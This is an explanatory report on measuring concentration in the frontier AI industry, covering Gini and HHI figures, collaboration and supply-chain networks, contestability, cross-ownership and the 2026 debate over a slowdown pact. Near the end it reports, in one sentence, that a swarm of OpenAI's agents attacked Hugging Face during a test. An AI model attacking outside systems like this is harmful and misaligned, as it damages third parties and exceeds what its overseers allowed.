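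Delays before release can also make the leaders look closer to their followers than they are. Suppose the leading closed developers wait six months before releasing a model, while open-weight developers publish theirs immediately. If the open-weight models trail the released closed models by four months, the open-weight developers are ten months behind. An analyst who counted every developer within six months of the frontier would wrongly include them.

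The ranking of the leaders could also be wrong if one of them holds back more than the others. Estimates of compute use are less vulnerable to this because they include the chips that train and run unreleased models. If a developer reserved its best models for its own researchers, its compute use would still show a large effort, even if falling sales suggested it had stopped competing.

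## Collaboration networks and their limits

Shares of compute, papers or revenue describe each developer separately, but developers also write papers together, invest in one another, and buy and sell chips, data and models. Analysts can map these connections as a network and calculate how central each organisation is. The most central organisations are not necessarily the leading ones, because an organisation can score highly for reasons that have little to do with frontier development.

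### Building a network

A network consists of nodes, here organisations, and the ties between them. Two institutions have a tie in a research-paper network if their researchers wrote a paper together, and two developers have a tie in a shared-code network if they contributed to the same project. Business ties usually have a direction, from supplier to customer or from investor to recipient, as do job changes in a talent-flow network.

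The analyst has to decide whether ten joint papers between two institutions count as one tie or ten. The analyst also needs a rule for papers with many partners. If every pair of institutions on a paper gets a tie, a paper from m institutions creates m(m − 1)/2 ties. A paper from ten institutions then creates 45 ties, compared with one for a paper from two, so a single large consortium can outweigh dozens of ordinary collaborations.

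Suppose five organisations have five ties between them. A, B and C all work with each other, C also works with D, and D works with E.

| Organisation | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.19 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0.28 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 0.21 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |

Degree is the number of ties an organisation has. Betweenness is the number of pairs of other organisations whose shortest connection runs through it. If a pair has several equally short connections, each counts as a fraction. C lies between A and D, A and E, B and D, and B and E, so its betweenness is 4. Published scores usually divide this count by the number of possible pairs, which is six here, so C scores 0.67 and D scores 0.50.

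A and D have the same degree, but the other four would still be connected if A shut down, whereas E would lose its only link to the rest if D shut down.

PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, imagines someone wandering through the network. At each step the wanderer usually follows a random tie, but 15% of the time jumps to a random organisation. An organisation's PageRank is the fraction of time the wanderer spends there:

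PRᵢ = 0.15/n + 0.85 Σ(PRⱼ/kⱼ)

The sum covers each organisation j tied to i, and kⱼ is the degree of j. E's only partner is D, so E's PageRank is 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.21/2, or 0.12. D scores higher than A and B because the only tie a random walker can follow from E leads back to D.

If the ties in a network have a direction, PageRank's random walker can follow them only in that direction. When ties run from suppliers and investors to the companies they supply or fund, a company's PageRank score therefore rises from receiving chips and money rather than from providing them.

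### Measuring how unevenly ties are spread

An analyst can calculate a Gini coefficient or an HHI from degrees just as from chips. Each of the five ties in the example has two ends, so the five degrees add up to 10 and the shares are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The Gini coefficient is 0.16 and the HHI is 0.22, equivalent to about 4.5 organisations with equal degrees.

The HHI for ties has a lower ceiling than the HHI for compute. No organisation can have more than half of all tie ends, because the other end of every tie belongs to someone else. If one developer took part in every tie and had one with each of its n − 1 partners, the HHI would be 0.25 + 1/(4(n − 1)). With a thousand partners, that is about 0.25, the same as in a market with four equal firms, even though one developer dominates the network completely. Comparing the HHI for ties with merger thresholds, or with the HHI for chips,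 therefore makes little sense.

### Joint patents, papers and code

Jointly owned patents are one record of joint development. In *The hidden structure of innovation networks*, Emer, Gallo and colleagues (2026) used patents from 2020 to 2024 to connect organisations in AI, biotechnology and semiconductors. They kept the 500 organisations with the most-cited patents in each field, sorted them into 9 to 15 clusters, and drew Lorenz curves of the clusters' citations. Citations were most unequally distributed across clusters in AI.

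That result is about citations, however. The number of ties gives a different ranking. Emer and colleagues report the coefficient of variation of the degrees (CV), which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The HHI follows directly from it:

HHI = (1 + CV²)/n

| Field | Ties | CV of degrees | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 923 | 1.99 | 0.010 | 101 |
| Biotechnology | 888 | 2.70 | 0.017 | 60 |
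| Semiconductors | 870 | 1.43 | 0.006 | 164 |

Collaboration ties are more concentrated in biotechnology than in AI, and biotechnology has the higher coefficient of variation whether the networks include 300, 500 or 700 organisations. AI's innovation network is the most unequal in how often other patents cite each cluster, but not in how collaboration ties are distributed.

Neither ranking is very informative about frontier developers. The main hubs in the AI network are Huawei, Samsung and KAIST, a South Korean university. The patent classes that count as AI include augmented reality and biometrics. A developer that owns all its patents alone has no ties in the network.

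Research papers show another set of hubs. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) covers 20,549 papers presented at two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. Of these, 1,919 had authors from both companies and academia. Microsoft Research Asia contributed to 612 of them and Alibaba to 544, compared with 98 for Meta and 57 for Google.

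Meta and Google are missing from the study's network diagram, which shows only pairs of institutions with more than five joint papers, but they could still have had many partners. If Meta wrote 98 joint papers and at most five with any one institution, it had at least 20 partners. By the same reasoning, Google had at least 12. The cut-off removes companies that work occasionally with many universities and keeps those that work regularly with one or two.

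Developers also build models together in the open. In a 2024 study, Osborne, Ding and Kirk analysed activity in about 348,000 model repositories on Hugging Face. They found a core of prolific developers and a large periphery, and 89% of developers had no collaborators. Among the rest, collaboration tended to be mutual, whether or not a developer was in the core.

A Gini coefficient that included the isolated developers would mostly reflect how many of them there are. Only 11% of developers are connected, so the formula used earlier for companies that hired nobody gives a coefficient of at least 0.89, even if every connected developer has the same number of ties. Including the isolated developers would not change the HHI.

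An isolated company can also be important, because it can publish a widely used model without letting any outsider work on it. Osborne and colleagues found that a handful of companies made most of the models that other people widely used in demonstration apps on the platform.

### Mapping business ties

The most ambitious of these networks covers business relationships. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 model providers, or "seeds", including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as much smaller companies such as Reka and LightOn.

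For each seed and each month since November 2022, a program searches Google for the seed's name together with words such as "partnership", "deal" or "investment". It runs one search of the whole web and one each of TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance, then downloads the pages it can reach.

A language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, reads each page twice and lists every relationship it finds between two organisations, along with its type, direction and status. For example, it records Amazon's agreement to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic as an established investment, with an arrow from Amazon to Anthropic.

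After removing unclear and irrelevant entries, Cen and colleagues had about 100,000 relationships. They merged different names for the same organisation, so DeepMind and Alphabet both became Google, and dropped organisations with fewer than three entries. They also combined reports of the same type of relationship between the same pair in the same month. This left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties up to October 2026.

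The extraction seems accurate. Cen and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen relationships against their sources. They found 45 correct and one with the wrong status, and could not verify the other four. This test does not measure how many relationships the search missed.

Google has the most ties, with 1,345, followed by Nvidia with 1,163, Microsoft with 1,031, OpenAI with 981 and Anthropic with 771. Google also has the highest betweenness. OpenAI has the highest PageRank, probably because so many suppliers and investors have arrows pointing to it. Nvidia reaches 1,817 organisations within two steps along the arrows, more than any other organisation.

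To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues kept only established ties between companies and calculated each company's share of them.

| Ties | Companies | Gini | Share of the top tenth | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 0.800 | 0.020 | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.012 | 83 |
| Supply | 1,705 | 0.831 | 0.792 | 0.025 | 40 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 0.855 | 0.054 | 18 |
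| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 0.711 | 0.026 | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 0.846 | 0.036 | 28 |

Ties involving compute and models are more concentrated than the network as a whole, by both the Gini coefficient and the HHI. Cen and colleagues call the whole network highly concentrated. It is very unequal, but its HHI of 0.020 is low by most standards, even allowing for the index's lower maximum here. The largest company's share cannot exceed the square root of the HHI, so no company has more than about 14% of the tie ends.

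### A trend that points both ways

Cen and colleagues also calculated these measures for each three-month period from December 2022 to June 2026. The Gini coefficient, the top tenth's share and 1/HHI all trended upward. From this, they conclude that concentration is rising even as more companies join the network, because the largest companies' activity is growing faster than the fringe's.

The first two trends support the conclusion only if concentration means inequality. The third contradicts it, because a rising 1/HHI means a falling HHI. Cen and colleagues themselves say that a large 1/HHI indicates a more equal distribution, so they seem to have misread the trend.

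The Gini coefficient, the effective number and the top tenth's share can all rise together if many small companies enter. The first two rose when 92 tiny entrants joined the earlier example of eight developers. The top tenth's share can rise because the top tenth of a longer list includes more companies.

Better coverage could also have contributed to the rise in measured inequality, because sparse records can understate inequality, as they can for hires. The number of recorded ties grew throughout the period, most sharply between late 2024 and early 2025. The safest reading is that inequality among the recorded companies rose after 2023, while concentration, measured by the HHI, fell.

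### Developers that work alone

A developer that works alone has no ties in a collaboration network, however capable it is. Zhang, Kostikova and colleagues (2023) ranked the AI papers posted on arXiv between January and September 2023 by citations, adjusting for the week each appeared. Meta contributed to six of the top 40, more than any other institution, but tended to publish without outside authors. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore contributed to four, usually with partners.

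When Zhang and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors, Nanyang's four papers counted as 1.49. A co-authorship network would do nearly the opposite, ignoring the papers a company wrote alone and giving more weight to those with many partners. The top-ranked paper, the technical report on OpenAI's GPT-4, would have added no ties to the network because at the time it named only OpenAI as its author.

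Secrecy leaves gaps in collaboration networks. Developers that are selective about what they publish drop out of co-authorship networks, and companies do not announce all their contracts. Cen and colleagues use only public documents, so their network omits undisclosed deals and gives too much weight to prominent companies.

A merger also removes any tie between the two companies from the network. If C bought D in the five-node example, their combined share of tie ends would fall from 5/10 to 3/8. If share were measured by chips instead, the merged company's share would be the sum of the two. Google designs its own AI chips and trains its own models on them, but the business network omits this connection because both ends belong to Google. If DeepMind bought the same chips from an independent supplier, it would appear better connected even though it would be less self-sufficient.

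### Large and small ties count alike

Cen and colleagues' network includes a data relationship between Google and the AI start-up Inflection, based on a privacy policy in which Inflection explains what information it receives when someone signs in with a Google account. Amazon's multibillion-dollar investment in Anthropic also counts as one tie in the month of the report.

Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their ties measure the number of relationships, not market strength. They think measured concentration would probably be higher if they weighted companies by revenue. That seems plausible, since the largest deals involve the same few companies.

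Weighting ties by value would be difficult, however. Thirty-one documents from February 2026 reported on Nvidia's investment in OpenAI. One described a letter of intent for up to $100 billion, while another said that Nvidia was close to a deal for about $20 billion. Many partnerships have no published value.

Co-authorship has a similar problem because, as Klinger and colleagues point out, many academics who work with large technology companies also hold jobs there. Depending on the analyst's rules, a paper written by one such person alone could count as a tie between a university and a company, with the same weight as a year-long project involving fifty people.

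### Press coverage creates ties

A network built from news reports partly measures what journalists find interesting. About 45% of the relationships that Cen and colleagues extracted came from Yahoo Finance, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, the three sites that the program searched separately. These outlets cover start-up funding and product launches more thoroughly than long-standing supply contracts.

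The network can include journalists. For example, it lists a data relationship from Meta to TechCrunch because Meta answered the outlet's questions about how the company uses people's photos to train AI.

Combining duplicate reports within each month removes some of the distortion. In April 2026, 35 documents described the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, and these count as one tie. But if journalists mention the partnership again in May, it counts as another tie. In the 48 months of data, Microsoft and OpenAI have an investment tie in every month, a partnership tie in 47 and a supply tie in 39. That adds up to 134 ties, although the two companies did not start a new relationship each month.

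A supply contract that journalists reported only once would count as a single tie, however long it lasted. This affects the concentration figures because they use the monthly counts. About 80% of monthly ties appear in only one document, so a small change in coverage could easily add or remove them.

### The starting list shapes the result

The 15 organisations with the most ties in Cen and colleagues' main ranking are all seeds, as are the 15 with the most supply ties. Some would presumably rank highly in any network, but the search looks for seeds by name every month and finds other companies only when they appear in the results.

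A simple calculation shows roughly how much inequality this could create. Merging DeepMind and Google AI, which are both seeds, leaves 35 seeds. Suppose every tie joined a seed to one of the other 3,642 companies, and ties were spread evenly within each group. The seeds would be 1% of the companies but have half the tie ends, giving a Gini coefficient of 0.49 and an HHI of 0.007, equivalent to 139 companies with equal shares.

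The actual figures of 0.835 and 0.020 are well above this baseline, so the search design alone doesn't explain them, though it could account for more than half of the Gini coefficient. A network seeded with chip makers or cloud companies would have different hubs and possibly a quite different level of concentration.

The search can also make the leading seeds look smaller than they are. It collects at most 60 results a month for each seed, which may include nearly everything written about a little-known start-up but not about OpenAI. In a network of investments from the first half of 2026, Contextual AI and Reka rank among the top ten hubs alongside Microsoft and Amazon. The two start-ups' high ranking probably reflects the search more than their importance.

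The seed list omits the major developers Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi. The searches are also in English and use San Francisco as their location. The network is therefore a poor basis for comparing Chinese developers with American ones.

Cen and colleagues argue that their coverage of models is fairly good because the effective number of companies in that part of the network, 28, is lower than the number of seeds. But the effective number would also be low if the search had missed most ties between other companies, so the figure could reflect either good coverage of a concentrated industry or poor coverage of a dispersed one.

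### Snowflake and xAI

Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies, has 481 ties in the main ranking, almost as many as Meta and more than twice xAI's 206. Its betweenness is also three times xAI's, and higher than Amazon's. Yet xAI trains frontier models and had one of the largest stocks of compute of any frontier developer at the end of 2025.

The difference comes largely from what the two companies do. Snowflake's business depends on connecting its platform to other companies' software, and it offers its customers models from developers such as Google. Each connection gives it a reason to issue a press release. Snowflake's website supplied 197 of the pages the program downloaded, more than Anthropic's, while xAI's website is not among the 25 most common sources.

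Training a large model, by contrast, requires a lot of chips but not necessarily many partners. Elon Musk's other companies can also supply much of what xAI needs. After SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, journalists may have attributed some of xAI's deals to SpaceX, which would lower xAI's count further.

Ranking frontier developers by degree would put Snowflake, a data-storage company, well ahead of xAI. PageRank also puts Snowflake ahead, with a score of 0.0130 to xAI's 0.0085. These scores may correctly describe the two companies' places in the business network, but they are bad evidence of who is developing frontier AI.

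### Dependence or strength

A tie between two companies can give one of them power while weakening the other. In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. The contract adds the same amount to both companies' degrees in the network, although Microsoft gained sales and OpenAI took on a very large obligation to pay.

Counting incoming and outgoing ties separately helps with supply contracts but is less useful for investments, because an investment tie has the same direction whichever side has more leverage. Amazon's stake in Anthropic may give Amazon influence, but a developer that many investors want to fund can also negotiate better terms with each of them.

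Partnerships are harder still to interpret because they usually have no direction, and they are among the most common relationships in the network. When IBM adds OpenAI's models to its consulting software, for example, the two companies appear in the network as equal partners. IBM could probably replace OpenAI with another developer, and OpenAI has many other customers, so neither may depend much on the other.

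The number of ties can also fall as dependence grows. A developer that rents chips from five cloud companies has more ties than one that rents them all from a single company, but is less vulnerable if one supplier raises its prices or cuts it off.

### What a network can show that shares cannot

The best argument for studying networks is that dependence is itself worth measuring. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures advanced chips for Nvidia and many of its competitors. It has practically no share of the compute that frontier developers own or use, and it releases no frontier models. A table of developers' shares would not show that most of them rely on the same manufacturer.

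Cen and colleagues rank the companies in their supply network using a method called SpringRank, which places TSMC at the top. SpringRank treats each tie as a spring that pulls the supplier one level above its customer, then finds the positions that put the least total strain on the springs. In a simple chain from a chip maker to a cloud company to a developer, each company ends up one level above the next. If the developer also supplies the cloud company with models, the two springs between them pull in opposite directions and both companies end up on the same level.

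TSMC scores 1.60, followed by the chip company Groq at 1.41 and the cloud company Crusoe at 1.25. Government bodies and large corporate customers such as Uber are at the bottom. TSMC was not a seed, so its position doesn't come from a search for its name. SpringRank depends more on the direction of a company's ties than on their number, so it should be less sensitive to press coverage than degree is.

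The same method partly corrects the result for Snowflake. Among ties that involve models, Snowflake has one of the lowest scores because it mostly receives models from others. A ranking by degree credits Snowflake with those models as if they were its own.

Networks can also show how easily one company's problems could spread. Cen and colleagues used an algorithm to sort organisations into communities that have more ties among themselves than expected by chance. They then counted how many organisations each one is tied to outside its own community. For compute and hardware, Nvidia has 165 such ties and AMD, the next highest, has 48, so trouble at Nvidia would probably reach more of the industry than trouble at any other chip supplier. For models, the leaders are much closer, with 213 for OpenAI, 177 for Google and 168 for Anthropic.

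Some of these communities include companies that are usually listed separately. OpenAI is in one with Microsoft, Oracle, AMD and SoftBank, while Anthropic is in another with Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir. However, the communities are loose groups rather than rival camps, since about 55% of all ties run between them.

Money can also circulate among AI companies in ways that market shares don't show. Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 helped found the investment firm MGX, which invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI buys cloud services from Microsoft. Nvidia has also invested in xAI, which uses Nvidia's chips. Revenue figures count the resulting sales like any others, although the seller's own investments may fund some of the demand.

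An organisation's position in the network does not necessarily reflect its importance. ASML makes machines that TSMC needs to produce its most advanced chips, so it should rank above TSMC. It is absent from the top of the list, perhaps because Cen and colleagues ranked only organisations with at least 50 ties. The cloud companies GMI Cloud and IREN rank above Broadcom, which helps Google produce its AI chips. A customer of either cloud company could probably find another supplier within months, but Google would find it much harder to replace Broadcom. Identifying a chokepoint requires knowing how quickly customers could switch suppliers, which the dataset does not record.

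## What a concentration figure does and does not show about power

People who quote a concentration figure for AI usually want to say something about power. Their argument tends to have four steps:

1. A few developers hold most of some input, such as compute.
2. That input makes their models more capable.
3. More capable models give them control over markets, and perhaps over society.
4. The developers are either independent, so that each one's share matters, or act as a bloc, so that their combined share matters.

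A Gini coefficient or an HHI is evidence only for the first step. The other steps need separate evidence, and for frontier AI that evidence is mixed.

### From compute to capability

The main reason to expect the largest developers to stay ahead is economies of scale, because developers pay most of their costs before the first sale. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) adds that one model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so its developer can spread the training cost over many uses.

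The number of developers a market can support is roughly its total profit before fixed costs, divided by the fixed cost of staying competitive. If that profit is $60 billion and staying competitive costs $10 billion, the market can support six developers. If the profit doubles in a year and the cost triples, it can support only four. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether the profit or the cost would grow faster. So far, Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its spending on compute. Revenue rose twelvefold in 2025, according to Reuters, while Epoch AI finds that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. But the company's operating loss also more than doubled in 2025, to over $8 billion.

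*The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026) argues that concentration is inherent in the technology because developers improve their models mainly by using more compute and data, and each round of investment gives the leaders an advantage in the next.

However, developers with less compute have repeatedly caught up. In September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and several of these models were free to download. A large share of compute may therefore give a developer a lead of some months rather than a permanent one. But these developers had passed an old model without necessarily catching up with OpenAI, which had updated GPT-4 seven times by then and was still first in the ranking that Korinek and Vipra used.

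Followers may find it harder to catch up if AI does more of the research. A developer with better internal models can build the next ones faster, and Korinek and Vipra warn that its lead could keep growing unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly. In September 2026, the blogger Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that others would struggle to catch OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then led the Intelligence Index between late October and mid-November, before Anthropic retook first place. Alberto's judgement was therefore probably premature, at least for Google.

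A developer's share of compute is good evidence of whether it can train at the largest scale, but much weaker evidence of whether it will have the best model in a year.

### From capability to market power

A market with few firms can still be very competitive. In Cournot's model, where firms choose how much to produce, two equal firms have an HHI of 0.50 and a profit margin of 25% if the elasticity of demand is 2. In Bertrand's model, where firms choose prices, two equal firms also have an HHI of 0.50. But if their products and costs are identical, each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls until neither makes a profit.

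Korinek and Vipra thought the market in late 2024 was close to Bertrand's model of price competition. When people compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, OpenAI's best model had only about a 55% chance of beating Google's. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Yet spending was highly concentrated at the end of 2023, when OpenAI received 39% of it and Microsoft, which was selling OpenAI's models, received another 30%.

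Measures of turnover can show some of what a single year's shares leave out. One simple measure is half the sum of the absolute changes in all developers' shares. If two developers go from shares of 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7, the HHI is 0.58 in both years, but turnover is 0.4, because 40% of the market has changed hands. If they had kept their original shares, the HHI would be the same and turnover would be zero.

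Contestability is how easily outsiders can enter a market or displace its leaders. The economist William Baumol argued in 1982 that even a monopolist has to keep its prices low if a newcomer could enter, take customers and leave without losing its investment.

Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the frontier is contestable for anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts", though very few can afford to. Exit is easier than the cost of data centres suggests, because a developer can rent them out, as SpaceXAI did when it leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. The cost of a training run is harder to recover because models go out of date quickly.

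The leading developers can also change places often when hardly any new ones join them. In November 2024, OpenAI ranked first and Anthropic fourth in an earlier version of the Arena ranking. Two years later, Anthropic led the Intelligence Index, and OpenAI had no model in Arena's top ten. But the developers near the top of either ranking in 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) were all in the top ten in 2024. That much rivalry is probably enough to keep prices down for customers, but it is less reassuring to anyone who worries that the same few companies make all the important decisions.

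The rivalry also may not last. Korinek and Vipra compare it to the early period of online platforms, when many firms lost money for years until one or a few survived and began to earn large profits. The comparison is imperfect because a ChatGPT user, unlike a social network user, gains little when other people join. The field could also shrink through an AI bust, which Wheeler compares to the railroad busts.

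### From market power to power over society

If AI could do any work that people do, the market for AI would be the whole economy. Korinek and Vipra argue that concentration would then probably bring the market's leaders unprecedented political power as well as profits. A high HHI today does not show that this possible future has arrived.

In September 2026, the heads of the four largest American labs called for slower AI development, and President Trump rejected the idea. This gave some evidence of how much power the leading developers already have. In Alberto's view, technology is a form of power, but not a greater one than political power.

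This is weaker evidence of government control than it seems, because the companies were asking for limits on themselves, and a refusal left them as free to develop AI as before. They also had some success. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that by November a White House accord had endorsed outside evaluators much like those that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed two months earlier.

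### The AI Power Disparity Index

In September 2025, a group of researchers proposed an AI Power Disparity Index to measure power more directly. They follow the political scientist Robert Dahl, who described power as a relationship in which one actor gets another to do something it would not otherwise do. On this view, a developer's power depends on who the other party is, so it may have a lot of power over universities and little over governments.

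The index would cover at least four groups: technology companies, governments, universities and civil society, which includes the general public. For each pair, it would describe six aspects of the power that one has over the other:

| Aspect | Example: a company's power over a university |
|---|---|
| Bases (resources) | The company's money and compute |
| Means (ways of using them) | Research grants and access to its models |
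| Scope (what they can affect) | The topics that academics study |
| Degree (how much they change it) | How much likelier academics are to study a topic |
| Cost to the first actor | What the company spends on grants |
| Cost to the second actor | Research the university gives up |

A share of compute belongs in the first row. It is a resource that has no effect on anyone until its owner uses it.

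The researchers did not set any weights or calculate any scores. They recommend that a panel of experts from all four groups choose the indicators using the Delphi method, in which experts answer surveys anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and answer again until their views stop changing. The anonymity is meant to keep prominent members from dominating, which matters when some members work for the companies whose power they are assessing. In its simplest form, the index would treat technology companies as one group, so it would not show how many frontier developers there were. The researchers suggest that a final version could divide this group.

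A general objection to composite indices is that the choice of weights can decide the result. Suppose developer A scores 0.9 for resources and 0.3 for means, while developer B scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, A ranks as more powerful, by 0.60 to 0.55. If resources get less than 44% of the weight, B ranks as more powerful. Agreement among experts on a weight would not make it correct.

This objection is weaker when one developer scores higher on every component, because that developer then ranks first whatever the weights. Publishing the components separately, as the researchers intend to do, would also let readers see whether the ranking depends on a weight they disagree with.

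### Rivals with a stake in each other

The HHI treats all developers as independent, but Google and Amazon own parts of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. The modified HHI (MHHI) takes such stakes into account. Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop introduced it in 1986 to study joint ventures, and Daniel O'Brien and Salop extended it to partial ownership in 2000. The formula is:

MHHI = Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼₖsⱼsₖ

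Here sⱼ and sₖ are the market shares of firms j and k, and wⱼₖ is how much firm j values a dollar of firm k's profit compared with a dollar of its own, so wⱼⱼ = 1. If no firm values another's profit, only the squared shares remain, and the MHHI equals the HHI.

The weights depend on who owns and controls each firm:

wⱼₖ = Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢₖ / Σᵢ γᵢⱼβᵢⱼ

In this formula, βᵢₖ is the fraction of firm k's profit that goes to investor i, and γᵢⱼ is that investor's share of control over firm j. Firm j therefore gives weight to firm k's profit if the investors who control j also receive part of k's profit.

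Suppose A and B each have half the market, which gives an HHI of 0.50. A then buys a non-voting stake that entitles it to 20% of B's profit. When A takes a customer from B, it now loses a fifth of the profit B would have made, so the weight w that A gives B's profit is 0.2. B's managers don't answer to A, so they still give A's profit no weight. The MHHI is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.55, although neither firm's market share has changed. In Cournot's model with an elasticity of 2, the average margin rises from 25% to 27.5%.

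A non-voting stake β in a rival adds β × s₁ × s₂ to the index, while a full merger adds 2 × s₁ × s₂. Control can matter far more than the size of the stake. If A's 20% stake also gave it complete control of B, the MHHI would be 1.80, well above the HHI's maximum of 1. A would keep all of its own profit but only a fifth of B's, so it would want B to lose customers to A.

Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after the company's stock market listing in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both stakes are non-voting. Amazon's would be 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares. These percentages assume a listing price in the middle of the planned range, so the final ones may differ slightly. Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI in July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the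 newsletter aicentral.

Google's stake in Anthropic makes little difference to the HHI for compute among the five leading labs at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind had 0.258 of the five labs' compute and Anthropic had 0.194, so a 13.7% stake would add 0.137 × 0.258 × 0.194, or 0.007, to an HHI of 0.222. This is only an illustration, because compute shares are not market shares. Amazon's and Microsoft's stakes add nothing because neither company is one of the five.

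Microsoft's stake in OpenAI affects the 2023 spending figures more. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google contribute 0.25 to the HHI if they count as three independent sellers. Giving Microsoft a non-voting stake of 27% in OpenAI raises this to 0.28, and treating the two as a single firm raises it to 0.48. An analyst who reported only one of these numbers would be assuming a lot about how Microsoft and OpenAI behave.

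The formula also assumes that whoever controls a firm wants it to make a profit. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* explains that Anthropic has three classes of shares that carry control but no financial value. If the people in control owned only such shares and had no stake in any rival, the formula would require dividing zero by zero.

Contracts can give one developer power over another without any ownership. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's main suppliers of compute and can see how Anthropic prices its models. Reuters reports that Anthropic warned investors that conflicts of interest could affect its access to compute. In 2024, when Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, Korinek and Vipra wrote that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI. The MHHI leaves out this kind of dependence, so it is best to report the main supply contracts alongside it.

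### Whether fewer developers would be safer

Some people think concentration makes AI more dangerous, while others think a few developers would agree on safety more easily. The question came up in practice on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

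*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July. It proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and eventually seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies.

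Any lab could slow down alone, as Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, but it would risk losing customers and investors to the rest. This is the main argument for an agreement, and economists' standard model of a cartel suggests that an agreement is easier to keep with few members. Suppose n equal firms share a profit every year as long as they all cooperate. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit once, after which cooperation ends and nobody earns anything. If each firm values next year's profit at a fraction δ of this year's, cooperating is worthwhile when:

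δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

With four firms, collusion can last only if the discount factor δ, the weight each firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 0.75. With forty firms, δ has to be at least 0.975, so even slightly impatient firms would cheat.

A lab that cheats on an agreement to slow down gains a lead over the others. In the model, the other labs can detect the cheating and punish it afterwards. But if a few months of secret progress gave one lab a decisive lead, the others might have no effective way to punish it, and even two labs could fail to cooperate. That is a good reason to begin with evaluators, whom Amodei sees as the key to verifying any commitments.

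More developers may also mean more chances of an accident. If each one independently had a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the overall chance would be 8% with four developers and 18% with ten. But the 2% is invented, and each developer's real risk could well depend on how many rivals it has. Competition may lead developers to cut corners on safety, but a developer without competitors may face less scrutiny.

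Critics answer that a group small enough to agree on safety could also agree to keep others out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that safety rules would burden new companies far more than Anthropic, which can easily afford to comply. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that no one could sell generic drugs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting a handful of companies police themselves, especially when the proposal comes from the company that is winning.

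Others object to the remedy because they want AI to be widely available. The investor David Sacks said Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute". Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks expects a regulator to create long approval queues and put the United States at a disadvantage to China.

Four consumers took the cartel accusation to court on 18 September, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to improve their products more slowly. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements and does not dispute that the safety concerns are real. The plaintiffs accept that AI development needs to slow down. They object to private companies arranging the slowdown among themselves, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust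 lawsuit*.

A concentration figure may have little bearing on whether AI developers can legally agree to slow down. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, including plain agreements to restrict output, as illegal without examining their effect on the market. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow down this way, and that a safety justification would then probably not save it. The developers' market shares would matter only if the court instead weighed the agreement's benefits against its harms. The firm thinks a court would take a very different view of an agreement to fund safety research together while each company sets its own pace.

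Amodei's proposal anticipated the antitrust problem by mentioning government mediation or a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver "a ruse". PYMNTS reports in *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

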